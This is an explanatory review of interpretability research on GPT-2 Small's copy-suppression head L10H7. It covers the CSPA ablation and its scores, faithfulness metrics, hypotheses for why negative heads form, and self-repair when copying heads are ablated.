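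They also tried the reverse, adding extra copies of L9H9's output to the negative heads' input. The more they added, the more the heads attended to the right name. This worked even when they added only the part along the name's unembedding direction, so the prediction itself does affect the heads' attention. But here too, it is only part of the signal. When they broke down L10H7's preference for the right name, the rest of the name movers' output contributed slightly more than that direction did.

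On IOI, the correct answer is always a name that the model has to copy from earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 does harm on every prompt by opposing copying. In the proverb and the Adobe example, copying was the mistake, so the same behavior can help.

A suppressing head can also help on IOI if other heads copy the wrong name. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found this in Pythia models, where the suppressing head became active later in training than the copying heads.

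### Why the head opposes repeated patterns

Anti-induction has a similar explanation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "prefix matching" for the way an induction head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. An anti-induction head seems to find its target in the same way, but it lowers that token's logit.

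When a text mentions "Barack Obama" and later reaches "Barack" again, induction heads in earlier layers raise the logit of "Obama". By layer 10, "Obama" is both a current prediction and a word in the text, so L10H7 attends to the earlier "Obama" and lowers the word's logit.

On this account, the induction heads match the repeated "Barack" and predict the token that followed it earlier, and L10H7 suppresses that prediction. L10H7 appears to do prefix matching itself, but it only responds to what the induction heads predict. A test on repeated random tokens can't tell these two explanations apart, because the token that prefix matching would find is always the token that the induction heads predict.

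The prompt "All's fair in love and" distinguishes copy suppression from prefix matching. The word "and" appears only once, so a head that worked by matching earlier occurrences would not be directed to "love", yet L10H7 still suppresses it. IOI prompts provide similar evidence, since the name movers there select a name by eliminating the repeated one.

Heads' scores for opposing the correct token on IOI correlate strongly with their scores for doing so on repeated random tokens, which suggests that the same connection holds in other heads. L10H7 scored highest on both tasks.

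The correlation is weaker evidence than it might sound. McDougall and colleagues don't give a coefficient, and they report the correlation only for heads that scored positively on both tasks, which excludes any that support the right answer on one task and oppose it on the other. Some of the correlation could come from output size, since a head that writes large vectors can have a large effect on both tasks. Two heads could also get similar scores through different mechanisms.

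A second comparison partly fills this gap by replacing the IOI score with a score for copy suppression on OpenWebText, using only positions where the model's top prediction had already appeared in the text. No head opposed copying on one measure and supported it on the other. But some heads suppressed copies on web text without doing so on repeated random tokens, and others did the reverse. Copy suppression as L10H7 performs it therefore predicts anti-induction, but a head that shows only one of the two behaviours needs further explanation.

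The same question has come up for a third task, in which the prompt contains a false statement and the model can either repeat it or give the true answer. Earlier researchers proposed that certain heads help the model give the true answer by suppressing the false one. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that L10H7 may have a more general role, based on its behaviour on other datasets. The paper hypothesizes instead that these heads suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is false. If so, they should also make the model less likely to repeat a true statement.

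## How much of the head does copy suppression explain?

McDougall and colleagues got their figure of 76.9% by removing everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If the head does little else, the predictions should barely change. The result depends a good deal on how the researchers defined copy suppression and how they measured the change.

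### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The procedure, called copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), edits the head's contribution from each source token separately. At each position in a text it has four steps:

1. Apply the logit lens to the stream just before L10H7. This gives a probability for every token that already appears in the text.
2. Keep the contributions from the 5% of source tokens with the highest probabilities, and replace the others with their averages.
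3. Reduce each remaining contribution to the part that lies along the source token's own unembedding vector.
4. Delete that part too if it would raise the token's logit.

The first two steps restrict the QK circuit and the last two restrict the OV circuit. If r is what the head writes from a source token, and u is that token's unembedding vector scaled to length 1, then steps 3 and 4 keep only

min(0, r · u) · u

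In "All's fair in love and", the contribution from "love" passes step 2. If r · u is −1.5, the head can write −1.5u, which lowers the logit of "love". It can't write anything else from that position, such as a vector that would raise the logit of "war". In a text of 1,000 tokens, the contributions from 50 source tokens pass step 2.

CSPA restricts what the head writes much more than it restricts attention. It cuts each contribution from 768 numbers to one, but it uses the head's actual attention weight on "love" instead of calculating what that weight should be.

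### The score

The score compares two average KL divergences from the model's ordinary predictions. D_MA is the average when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect, and D_CSPA is the average when CSPA leaves copy suppression in place:

share explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

If the averages were 0.0100 and 0.0023, the share would be 77%. A share of 100% would mean that the restricted head leaves the model's predictions unchanged. A share of 0% would mean that the restricted head does no better than mean ablation, and the share can also be negative.

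On OpenWebText, the share explained by copy suppression was 76.9%. It was 95.2% with the QK restriction alone and 81.1% with the OV restriction alone, so most of the shortfall comes from restricting what the head writes.

Semantic copy suppression probably accounts for some of that. Suppose the head attends to "prisons" and writes a vector that points directly opposite the unembedding vector for "prison". The two words' unembedding vectors have a cosine similarity of, say, 0.52, the average that McDougall and colleagues found in cases of this kind. Step 3 keeps only the part of the written vector along "prisons", which reduces the logit of "prison" by 27% (0.52 squared) of the original amount. The score treats the rest as unexplained, although most people would call it the same algorithm.

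The researchers also sorted completions into 100 groups by how much mean ablation changed the model's predictions. In the group with the largest changes, CSPA explained 88.1% of the effect. Because the overall score is a ratio of averages, positions where the head has a large effect count for more than the many positions where it does almost nothing. The 76.9% is therefore a share of the total change in predictions and doesn't mean that the head suppresses copies 76.9% of the time.

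### Counting loss instead

KL divergence mostly reflects tokens that already have a high probability. Suppose an ablation cuts the correct token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the other tokens gain in proportion. The loss on that token rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. CSPA tends to miss changes like this, because step 2 selects tokens that the model already predicts strongly. *All's Fair in Love and Love* lists among the project's lessons that the team had used KL divergence for many measurements without realising that it was insensitive to changes in low-probability tokens.

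McDougall and colleagues therefore calculated the share in two other ways. One uses the average change in loss, so increases and decreases cancel. The other uses the average size of the change and ignores its direction. An invented example with two completions shows how far apart these can be:

| | First completion | Second completion | Average change | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
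| CSPA | +0.11 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Share explained | | | 80% | 60% |

For L10H7, CSPA explains 82% of the net effect on loss but only 45% of the absolute change. The 45% figure is more relevant to what the head does, because it reflects how closely the restricted head matches the real one on individual completions, while the 82% figure reflects the benefit the model gets from the head.

L10H7 makes the correct token less likely on almost as many completions as it makes it more likely. It can still help on average if the improvements are larger than the harms. For example, if it lowered the loss by 0.05 on 52 completions out of 100 and raised it by 0.033 on the other 48, the average improvement would be about 0.01, close to its measured direct effect. This pattern isn't limited to negative heads. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter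 of completions, and two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, have one on the majority while still helping on average.

Cases where the head does harm are compatible with the copy suppression account, as the IOI prompts show, provided CSPA reproduces the harm. McDougall and colleagues think the low figure of 45% probably comes from the many completions where the head isn't very useful. In the percentile with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute measure rises to 73.3%. Copy suppression therefore seems to describe the head's large effects well and its small ones rather poorly. The small ones may include other functions, or side effects with no function.

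### How well do other heads score?

A score of 76.9% is weaker evidence of copy suppression if heads that do something else score nearly as well. McDougall and colleagues expected CSPA to recover less from heads that aren't negative heads, and ran it on all 36 heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but the QK and OV restrictions also recovered more than half of the KL divergence for many of the others.

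One plausible reason for this is that late heads of several kinds may get much of their effect from tokens the model is already predicting, in which case step 2 would keep most of what they do. Another is that the researchers also ran a version that kept the positive parts in step 4, which would preserve much of what a copying head does.

0% is the wrong baseline for judging L10H7's score of 76.9%. If heads with other functions typically scored 50%, to take an illustrative figure, L10H7 would cover (76.9 − 50) / (100 − 50), or about 54%, of the distance from that baseline to a perfect score, compared with 76.9% from a baseline of 0%.

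The scores of other heads suggest that part of any head's effect can survive CSPA for reasons more general than copy suppression. This is a problem for the wording of the paper's central claim, that *at least* 76.9% of the head's role is copy suppression, because "at least" is accurate only if everything that survives is copy suppression. The claim that copy suppression is the head's main function is better supported, because it also rests on the head's weights and its top rank in this comparison.

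*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in studying whether models explain their own decisions truthfully. Swapping in an activation from another run can change a model's explanation just by disturbing the model, regardless of what information the activation carries. Only the part of the effect that is specific to the claim being tested is evidence for that claim.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used controls of this kind in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They then replaced heads' real attention with the programs' output, starting with the heads whose programs matched best, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss). For comparison, they gave the same heads programs from the wrong category, or set their output to zero.

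The wrong programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. Setting heads to zero was a much harder baseline to beat. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the right programs did no better than zeroing until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads replaced were mostly attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect on the model. If a researcher had reported only that the programs preserved the model's performance, those heads would have looked like successes.

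They also found that for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 Small, the best-fitting program was one the language model had written for a different head. Some of those programs were general enough to fit several heads, so a good fit is weak evidence that a description captures something particular to one head.

### Rebuilding the head's attention

Since CSPA uses the head's real attention weights, it can't show whether the copy suppression account predicts them. McDougall and colleagues tested this separately by recalculating the attention score for each source token using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding vector. If the strength of the prediction determines attention, this part should be enough to reproduce the head's attention.

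| How the test sets the head's attention | KL divergence recovered |
|---|---|
| Real weights, keeping the 5% of source tokens the model predicts most strongly | 95.2% |
| Weights rebuilt from each token's unembedding vector | 25% |
| The same, with related tokens and learned factors added | 61% |

None of these tests restricts what the head writes, so the 25% should be compared with 95.2%, not 76.9%. The head's effect comes mostly from tokens that the model is predicting, but the simplest measure of those predictions is a poor guide to how much attention the head gives each token.

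The simple version often failed on proper nouns. The real head attended most to a capitalised word about nine times as often as the rebuilt one did. To improve the rebuilt head, the researchers included the unembedding vectors of related tokens, so that a prediction of "prison" could direct attention to "prisons". They also fitted a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, more than 100,000 numbers in all. They measured the 61% on text they hadn't used for fitting, so it isn't a result of memorising the test data. But a fitted multiplier only records that the head attends more readily to some tokens than to others, without explaining why.

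The factors may help with function words. "The" is among the tokens that L10H7 suppresses least, even though the trigger for copy suppression, taken literally, would apply to it at many positions, because nearly every text contains it and models often predict it. McDougall and colleagues note that function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens, which might make the model's predictions of them less confident. A full account of the head would need to specify which tokens the algorithm covers and how strongly.

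Some of the missing attention comes from a still unidentified part of the query that is perpendicular to the predicted token's unembedding vector. *All's Fair in Love and Love* suggests looking for it with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These weren't available when the team did its experiments.

### Missed cases or a broader function?

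McDougall and colleagues conclude from the 61% that L10H7 clearly has other important functions. But they interpret the worst failures differently, the 57 cases out of 6,000 where the rebuilt head gave a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the original model. In 39 of these, the real head had attended most to a capitalised word, a much higher share than such words make up in ordinary text. The researchers take this to mean that their method was missing cases of copy suppression, and that the head wasn't doing an entirely different task.

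That reading is plausible, since names such as "Adobe" are typical targets of the head. But attention to a capitalised word doesn't show that the model was about to predict that word, or that the head lowered its logit. The other 18 cases don't fit the pattern. The 57 failures make up less than 1% of the sample, so we can infer little from them about the smaller differences in the rest of the sample.

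Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online audit of the copy suppression claim, suggests that the head might have a broader function than copy suppression, such as detecting novelty or correcting predictions. Copy suppression would then be what this function does when the predicted token is already in the text.

When the model strongly predicts a word that isn't in the text, L10H7 should have little effect if it only suppresses copies, but should still lower the word's logit if it corrects predictions more generally. The 76.9% is an average over positions where the predicted word is in the text and positions where it isn't, so it can't show which account is right.

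The head's weights make the broadest version of the rival account less likely. The OV circuit mostly suppresses the attended token or a closely related one, so L10H7 has no obvious way to suppress a word unrelated to anything in the text. A moderately broader function is more plausible, and semantic copy suppression already goes beyond suppressing exact copies. A narrower function has less support, since the findings of *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* favour general copy suppression over selective suppression of false statements.

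The audit rates the evidence as "causally suggestive" and close to the next grade up. Two of its complaints seem fair: the paper relies on one ablation method and gives no confidence intervals. Others seem less fair. For example, Mechanistic Validity lists as untested whether a stronger copying signal leads to stronger suppression, but McDougall and colleagues did half of that test when they amplified a name mover's output and measured the head's attention.

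### What would count as an explanation?

Much of this disagreement comes from the lack of an agreed standard. *Causal Scrubbing*, an influential proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats an explanation as a claim about which activations a researcher can swap between inputs without changing the model's behaviour. If the explanation implies that a detail doesn't matter, the researcher replaces that detail with its value from another input and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

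CSPA has a similar logic to causal scrubbing, which McDougall and colleagues say inspired their loss measurements. But CSPA replaces the parts it drops with averages, while causal scrubbing uses real activations from other inputs. Causal scrubbing could also test the attention weights more strictly. If L10H7 attends to a token only because the model is predicting it, a researcher should be able to take the head's attention to "love" from one text and use it in another where the model predicts "love" equally strongly. This swap would probably do noticeable damage, given how poorly the unembedding vectors predicted attention.

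Geiger (2025) brings causal scrubbing, patching and circuit analysis into one mathematical framework, called causal abstraction, which treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers can then state precisely what a partial match between an explanation and a model means, but they still have to choose the interventions and decide how close a match is good enough.

The choices made in an ablation test of a circuit can change its result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six that every such test involves, including the size of the units, the values that replace them and the token positions. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way. A score of 76.9% from one study therefore isn't directly comparable with a similar score from another.

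In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores at least rank explanations correctly. They took pairs of circuits of equal size, found which one better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, and checked whether that circuit also had the better KL divergence score. Among circuits from four automated search methods, the worse circuit had the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The error rate also depended on the type of ablation. In a task about choosing a later year, where the candidates were altered versions of a known circuit, it was 4.4% with resample ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation.

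Geng and colleagues' explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the wrong preference reversed in 96. CSPA should be less affected by this problem because it measures the head's direct path to the logits, which bypasses later heads and MLPs. The choice of metric is a bigger concern for L10H7, given the gap between 76.9% and 45%.

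Even a high score wouldn't show that copy suppression is the only good description of the head. "Suppresses copies" and "corrects predictions, mostly by suppressing copies" could both score well on the same test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the premise that one behaviour can have several explanations that all meet the field's usual criteria. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites similar results, along with evidence that the coarser structure of circuits stays consistent across training and model size.

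*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, separates completeness (how much of the behaviour an explanation covers) from causal validity, which includes whether the components are specific to that behaviour. The 76.9% measures completeness. The high scores of other heads raise a doubt about specificity that a higher percentage for L10H7 alone wouldn't remove.

Another issue is that the researchers developed CSPA by repeated revision. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they would run a version, look for missed cases that resembled copy suppression, and adjust the procedure until it captured all of them. This led them to semantic copy suppression, but it also means they judged by eye what the ablation should keep. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that empirical work can rest on unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation,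 and these judgments are a likely place for them.

As a remedy, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting a numerical pass mark before the analysis, so that a claim that falls short has clearly failed and researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker one. McDougall and colleagues report no such mark, so readers have to judge whether 76.9% is a success or 45% a failure. The final procedure is probably too simple to overfit the sample of text. The greater risk is that the definition of copy suppression came to fit the head.

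We can also judge an explanation by how well it helps us predict what a model will do when its input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, edited prompts and asked AI agents to predict how a model's behaviour would change. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study didn't test descriptions of single heads. Copy suppression does support some predictions of this kind, such as the result of changing the name movers' output in the IOI task, but it doesn't give the size of the effect on a new prompt.

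## Why would training produce a head that opposes the model's own prediction?

Training raises the probability of correct tokens, so a head that works against the model's leading prediction can help or hurt, depending on how often that prediction is right.

### When lowering a logit reduces the loss

Because the model's probabilities come from a softmax, the slope of the loss on a single prediction with respect to the logit of any token t is

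slope = p(t) − y(t)

where p(t) is the probability the model gives t, and y(t) is 1 if t comes next and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over many positions gives

average slope = (mean probability of t) − (share of positions where t comes next)

If the average slope is positive, a small cut to the logit of t lowers the average loss. Suppose the model gives "love" a probability of 0.665 at a set of positions where "love" comes next only 40% of the time. The average slope is 0.265, and cutting the logit by 0.1 lowers the average loss by about 0.025.

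A model could predict "love" at the right rate over all text and still predict it too often at positions where the word has already appeared. A head that lowers the logit of "love" only at those positions would then reduce the loss, while lowering it by a constant amount everywhere would not.

For a cut of any size c, let p be the model's probability for t at each of these positions and f the share of them where t comes next. The average loss then changes by

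f · c + log[1 − p · (1 − e^(−c))]

In the three-token example about the proverb, p is 0.665 and L10H7 cuts the logit of "love" by 1.5. The second term is −0.727, so the loss falls by 0.727 when "love" is wrong. When "love" is right, the head has lowered the correct token's logit, and the loss rises by 1.5 − 0.727, or about 0.77. The rises and falls balance when f is 0.727 / 1.5, which gives the break-even figure of about 48%.

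Smaller cuts have a higher break-even point, which approaches 66.5% as the cut shrinks towards zero. If "love" were right 55% of the time, a cut of 1.5 would raise the average loss by 0.10, but a cut of 0.5 would lower it by 0.03. The best cut brings the probability down to the true frequency. A suppressing head therefore has to get the strength of its suppression roughly right, and McDougall and colleagues can't yet explain how it does this.

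The derivation also doesn't explain why a separate head does the suppressing. The slope for the logit of "love" is the same for every component that contributes to it, including the heads that copied "love", so training could have weakened those heads instead. One plausible reason it didn't is that copying is often right, and weakening it everywhere would make those predictions worse. Another is that heads in the same layer run in parallel, so several can each raise the logit of "love" without information about what the others are adding. A head in a later layer can respond to the total.

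### Three hypotheses

McDougall and colleagues say plainly that they don't know why language models form these heads. They offer three hypotheses, which they call speculative.

The first explanation is that negative heads reduce overconfidence in general. Very high confidence lowers the loss only slightly when the prediction is right, but raises it a lot when the prediction is wrong. Raising the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the loss by 0.009 if that token comes next. If another token comes next, the same increase has cut that token's probability to about a tenth of what it was, which adds 2.3 to the loss.

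The second, more specific hypothesis is that negative heads form to correct copying errors made by heads in early layers. Most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text, so the early heads may learn to copy them rather indiscriminately. Negative heads would then correct errors such as "All's fair in love and love."

The third concerns models that use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, as GPT-2 Small does. In these models, the current token's embedding passes along the residual stream to the unembedding, where it tends to raise that token's logit. Without correction, the model would tend to predict "and" straight after "and". Negative heads might form to cancel this effect.

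The third hypothesis is the weakest as a general account, because negative heads also appear in models with separate matrices. It could still help explain why negative heads are stronger in some models. The strongest that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and a set of GPT models from Stanford, each of which uses one matrix for both roles. But the hypothesis doesn't describe what L10H7 does in the finished model. At "and" in the proverb, the head suppresses "love", and its weights match predicted tokens much better than they match the current one. If the hypothesis is right, the head would mostly attend from a token to itself early in training. Researchers could check this in a model with saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from different stages of training).

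The head's weak suppression of function words fits all three hypotheses. Function words have short unembedding vectors, which may limit the model's confidence in them and also make the self-prediction small. Nearly every text contains "the", so seeing it once gives little reason to expect it again, and there is little naive copying to correct.

### Overconfidence or copying?

Two measurements support the first hypothesis. One uses entropy, −Σ p · log p, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads probability over many. McDougall and colleagues compared the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, as one might expect of components that help pick out the next token. L10H7 raises it more than any other head does, and L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it, but by less.

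The other measurement uses calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its predictions match how often those predictions are correct. The researchers scored the model on a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is a model that is always certain. They report that most heads increase overconfidence, while L10H7 reduces it.

They also write that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. This contradicts the rest of the result, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should leave the model more overconfident. They may just have reversed the direction in that sentence, but the contradiction makes the calibration result harder to rely on than the entropy result.

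Neither measurement can separate the first hypothesis from the second. A head that did nothing except suppress copied tokens would also raise the entropy, because the tokens it suppresses are ones the model strongly predicts. The three-token example shows how little entropy reveals about the method:

| | Original prediction | Logit of "love" cut by 1.5 | All logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 0.665 | 0.307 | 0.506 |
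| war | 0.245 | 0.506 | 0.307 |
| peace | 0.090 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Halving every logit reduces confidence generally. It raises the entropy by exactly as much as the targeted cut, but leaves "love" as the most likely prediction. If "war" comes next, the loss is 0.68 after the targeted cut and 1.18 after halving. If "love" comes next, halving increases the loss less than the targeted cut does.

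GPT-2 Small has components that work more like the right-hand column. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which are in the MLP layers and act through the final normalisation. If a component makes the residual stream vector longer without favouring particular tokens, the normalisation scales all the logits down together. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is an entropy neuron. The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which change how far the model's predictions are from the frequencies of tokens in text. Predictions tend to be closer to those frequencies when their entropy is high, so moving them closer is another way to make the model less confident.

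These neurons weaken the case that L10H7 exists to reduce confidence in general, because a model could do that with components that don't depend on which token it is predicting. L10H7 selects tokens already in the text, which suggests that copying is a distinct source of error. The first hypothesis could still be right about how the head began, if it lowered confidence more broadly early in training and became selective later.

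McDougall and colleagues similarly distinguish the reason a head forms from the main way it reduces the loss once training is over. For example, they suggest that L10H7 may have formed for some other reason and only later begun to suppress related words, such as "prison" after "prisons". They measured the head in GPT-2 Small only after training, so evidence about its origin has to come from studies of training.

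### When negative heads appear

If the second hypothesis is right, negative heads should form at about the same time as other heads start copying. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide a partial test in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used open models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they searched for the components that complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, then scored the attention heads they found for several known behaviours, including name moving and copy suppression.

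Name movers emerged after the models had trained on 2 to 8 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. Copy suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, though their speed and strength varied more from model to model. The second hypothesis predicts this timing, but the test is loose because name movers are only one kind of copying head and many things change in a model over those 6 billion tokens. The first hypothesis would predict much the same timing if a general need to reduce confidence arises once a model starts making confident predictions.

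The order in which the heads form would be more informative than their shared timescale, which doesn't show which kind came first. A head that corrects copying should develop after the copying heads, because before then there is no copying to correct. A more direct test would be to prevent the copying heads from forming and see whether the negative head still appeared.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the suppressing heads help with the naming task in Pythia, although L10H7 and L11H10 hurt it in GPT-2 Small. Pythia already strongly predicts both names before its suppressing heads act, and the heads lower the prediction for the name repeated most in the sentence, which is the wrong answer. A head's effect on one task therefore doesn't reliably show why training produced it.

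### A suppressing head with no prediction to correct

A much smaller model complicates the correction hypothesis. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers with no MLPs and usually two attention heads to sort lists of numbers. The input is a list of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, then a separator, then the same numbers in order. At each step after the separator, the model must predict the next-larger number in the list.

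In the standard version, the two heads ended up dividing the numbers between them, each copying from its own ranges. When the numbers in the lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head's ranges kept shrinking during training. That head then switched to lowering the logit of whatever number it attended to, across the entire vocabulary, while the other head did all the copying.

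This resembles L10H7, except that both heads are in the same layer. The suppressing head therefore receives nothing from the copying head and can't respond to its prediction, so it lacks the usual trigger for copy suppression. Training can still adjust the two heads together so that their combined output is better than either alone, but the suppressing head isn't detecting a mistake and fixing it.

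The effect on confidence is also the reverse of that in GPT-2 Small. When Urdshals and Urdshals mean-ablated the suppressing head, the model sorted just as accurately, but its loss and the entropy of its predictions rose slightly, so the head makes the model more confident. This fits the slope p − y. The model's top answer is always right, so any probability below 1 for that answer is too low, and extra confidence reduces the loss. Urdshals and Urdshals don't trace how a head that suppresses numbers makes the right one more probable. It would have to reduce the logits of the wrong numbers by more than that of the right one.

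Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that suppression calibrates the copying head, making a model that is often wrong less confident and a model that is always right more confident. This explanation is consistent with both cases but is so broad that almost any head that reduces the loss would fit it.

Their more useful results show when the suppressing head forms. Among datasets with similar average gaps, those whose gaps varied least in size produced a model in which one head did all the sorting and the other was practically switched off. With more variation, the second head became a suppressor, and with more still, the two heads divided the numbers between them. In models with three or four heads, two still divided the numbers, and the extra ones could become suppressors.

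Urdshals and Urdshals attribute this to weight decay, a common training method that pushes weights towards zero. When the data are too simple to need two sorting heads, weight decay shrinks the second until it is too weak to handle a range of its own. The weakened head can still lower the loss a little by adjusting the first head's output. On this account, the suppressing head exists because the model had more heads than it needed, and copying itself does not require one.

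Training history also matters. A model whose heads divided the numbers between them switched to suppression after further training on lists with small gaps, while a model that had already developed suppression kept it after further training on the standard lists. A head can therefore keep a role that the current data would not have produced.

The sorting study shows that a head can form with suppressing weights even though the model isn't overconfident and the head has no access to an earlier prediction. Suppressing weights alone are therefore not evidence of correction. This result may not apply directly to L10H7, because sorting has one right answer at each step and the researchers tried only a few random starting points. The stronger evidence of correction in L10H7 is that its attention changes when researchers change what the name movers predict.

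### What happens when the copying heads are removed

L10H7 responds to a prediction, so removing the source of the prediction also removes the suppression. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of "Anna", and L10H7 responds by subtracting 1. If a researcher ablates the name mover, the 3 is lost, but L10H7 also subtracts little because the model no longer predicts "Anna" so strongly. The logit difference therefore falls by only about 2, an example of self-repair.

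McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair in the naming task comes from negative heads. They ablated GPT-2 Small's name movers and recorded how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed. A component's share is its change divided by the sum of all the changes. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, together had a share of 39%. Some components can change in a way that lowers the logit difference further, which reduces the total, so 39% is not exactly the two heads' share of the repair.

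Much of the rest comes from the backup name movers, or backup heads, which work in the opposite way to negative heads:

| | Response when name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name | Median rank of the predicted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads (L10H7, L11H10) | Attend to it more | Lower its logit | 1 |
| Backup heads (L10H2, L10H10, L11H2) | Attend to it less | Raise its logit | 136 to 141 |

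The last column comes from the weights alone. McDougall and colleagues took the 141 names that GPT-2 Small represents as single tokens and calculated what a name mover would output after attending to each one. They then calculated how much attention a later head would give each of the 141 names in response to that output. For the negative heads, the name that the name mover had copied typically ranked first. For the three backup heads in the table, it ranked last or nearly last. When the name movers are removed, both kinds of head move the logit difference in the same direction, because negative heads suppress the name less and backup heads copy it more.

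The two kinds of head also seem to rely on different signals. Part of L10H7's response depends on the residual stream direction that represents a prediction of the name. When the researchers removed that direction from the changes in the backup heads' input, most of those heads behaved much as before. Something else in the name movers' output keeps the backup heads from attending to the name, and the paper doesn't identify it.

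L11H10 can also make up for the loss of L10H7. It is in the next layer and normally receives a stream in which L10H7 has already lowered the copied token's logit, so it has less left to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by hiding L10H7's output from all later components while leaving its direct effect on the logits in place. The loss rose by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 when L11H10 alone could still receive the output. Without this information, L11H10 probably suppresses a token that L10H7 has already suppressed, and the combined effect is too strong. The KL divergence hardly differed between the two tests, however, so this explanation may be incomplete.

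### Is self-repair a purpose or a by-product?

Ordinary training never removes a head, so the gradient doesn't favor backup heads for their ability to compensate for a lost one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is an exception and could encourage redundancy. But McDougall and colleagues report copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for these heads.

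Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that training had tuned models to repair themselves, but they came to doubt it. They ablated individual heads in several families of models on general text, whereas earlier studies had used narrow datasets or removed whole layers. Many late heads showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. When the same head was ablated, later components might restore almost none of its contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, so ablating a useful head sometimes improved the prediction. One would expect a mechanism tuned for recovery to be more consistent.

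Some of the repair happens because the final normalisation amplifies what remains after an ablation. The researchers estimate that this alone restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head contributes most. They treat the figure as rough because they had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a sensible average.

Another part of the repair works like copy suppression, but in MLP layers. Some neurons partly cancel what earlier heads have written, and when a head is removed, they have less to cancel. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the most important neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important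 on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest. A dedicated backup system for that head therefore seems unlikely.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair follows from a more general mechanism, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines the current prediction by reducing its remaining error. If an earlier head has already copied a name, later heads that could do the same do not. If it hasn't, the signal that a name should come next is still in the residual stream, and a later head responds to it. L10H7 fits this hypothesis well, since it acts on the current prediction and stops when that prediction is gone.

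They tested the idea by adding a head's own output back into its input. Some heads then contributed less, as if the job were already done. One of these, L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, contributed less the more of its output they added. They also gave backup name movers the residual stream that the ordinary name movers receive, and the backup heads began to move names. Backup heads sometimes do this on general text without any intervention, so "backup" may describe their role in one task more than their function.

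The hypothesis is probably true of only some heads. When induction heads are removed, other heads don't seem to compensate, although Rushing and Nanda base this on informal observation. Some heads in the naming task also depend on a fixed sequence of steps across layers, which doesn't look like repeated refinement of a guess.

On balance, the view that self-repair is a by-product has better support. Copy suppression reduces the loss in the intact model, so training has a reason to produce it even if no head ever fails. The repair follows because the head suppresses a token less when earlier heads predict it less strongly. A by-product can still be useful. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues saw one head become a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stop being one at about 30 billion, yet the model's performance on the task stayed stable. They think self-repair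 may help a model keep working while its heads change roles during training, but they didn't test this.

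## Which other general algorithms have been found in heads?

L10H7 corrects predictions that other heads make by copying, so the copying heads are a natural place to look for more general algorithms. Researchers have also described heads that change the token they copy, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday", and heads that write almost nothing for most of a text. These descriptions vary in completeness, with some covering what a head writes but not when it acts, and others covering only where it attends.

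### Induction heads and the heads they depend on

A previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it, whatever the tokens are, and writes information about that previous token into the residual stream. Its effect is mostly indirect, because later heads use this information, so a researcher who applied only the logit lens to its output could easily underestimate its importance.

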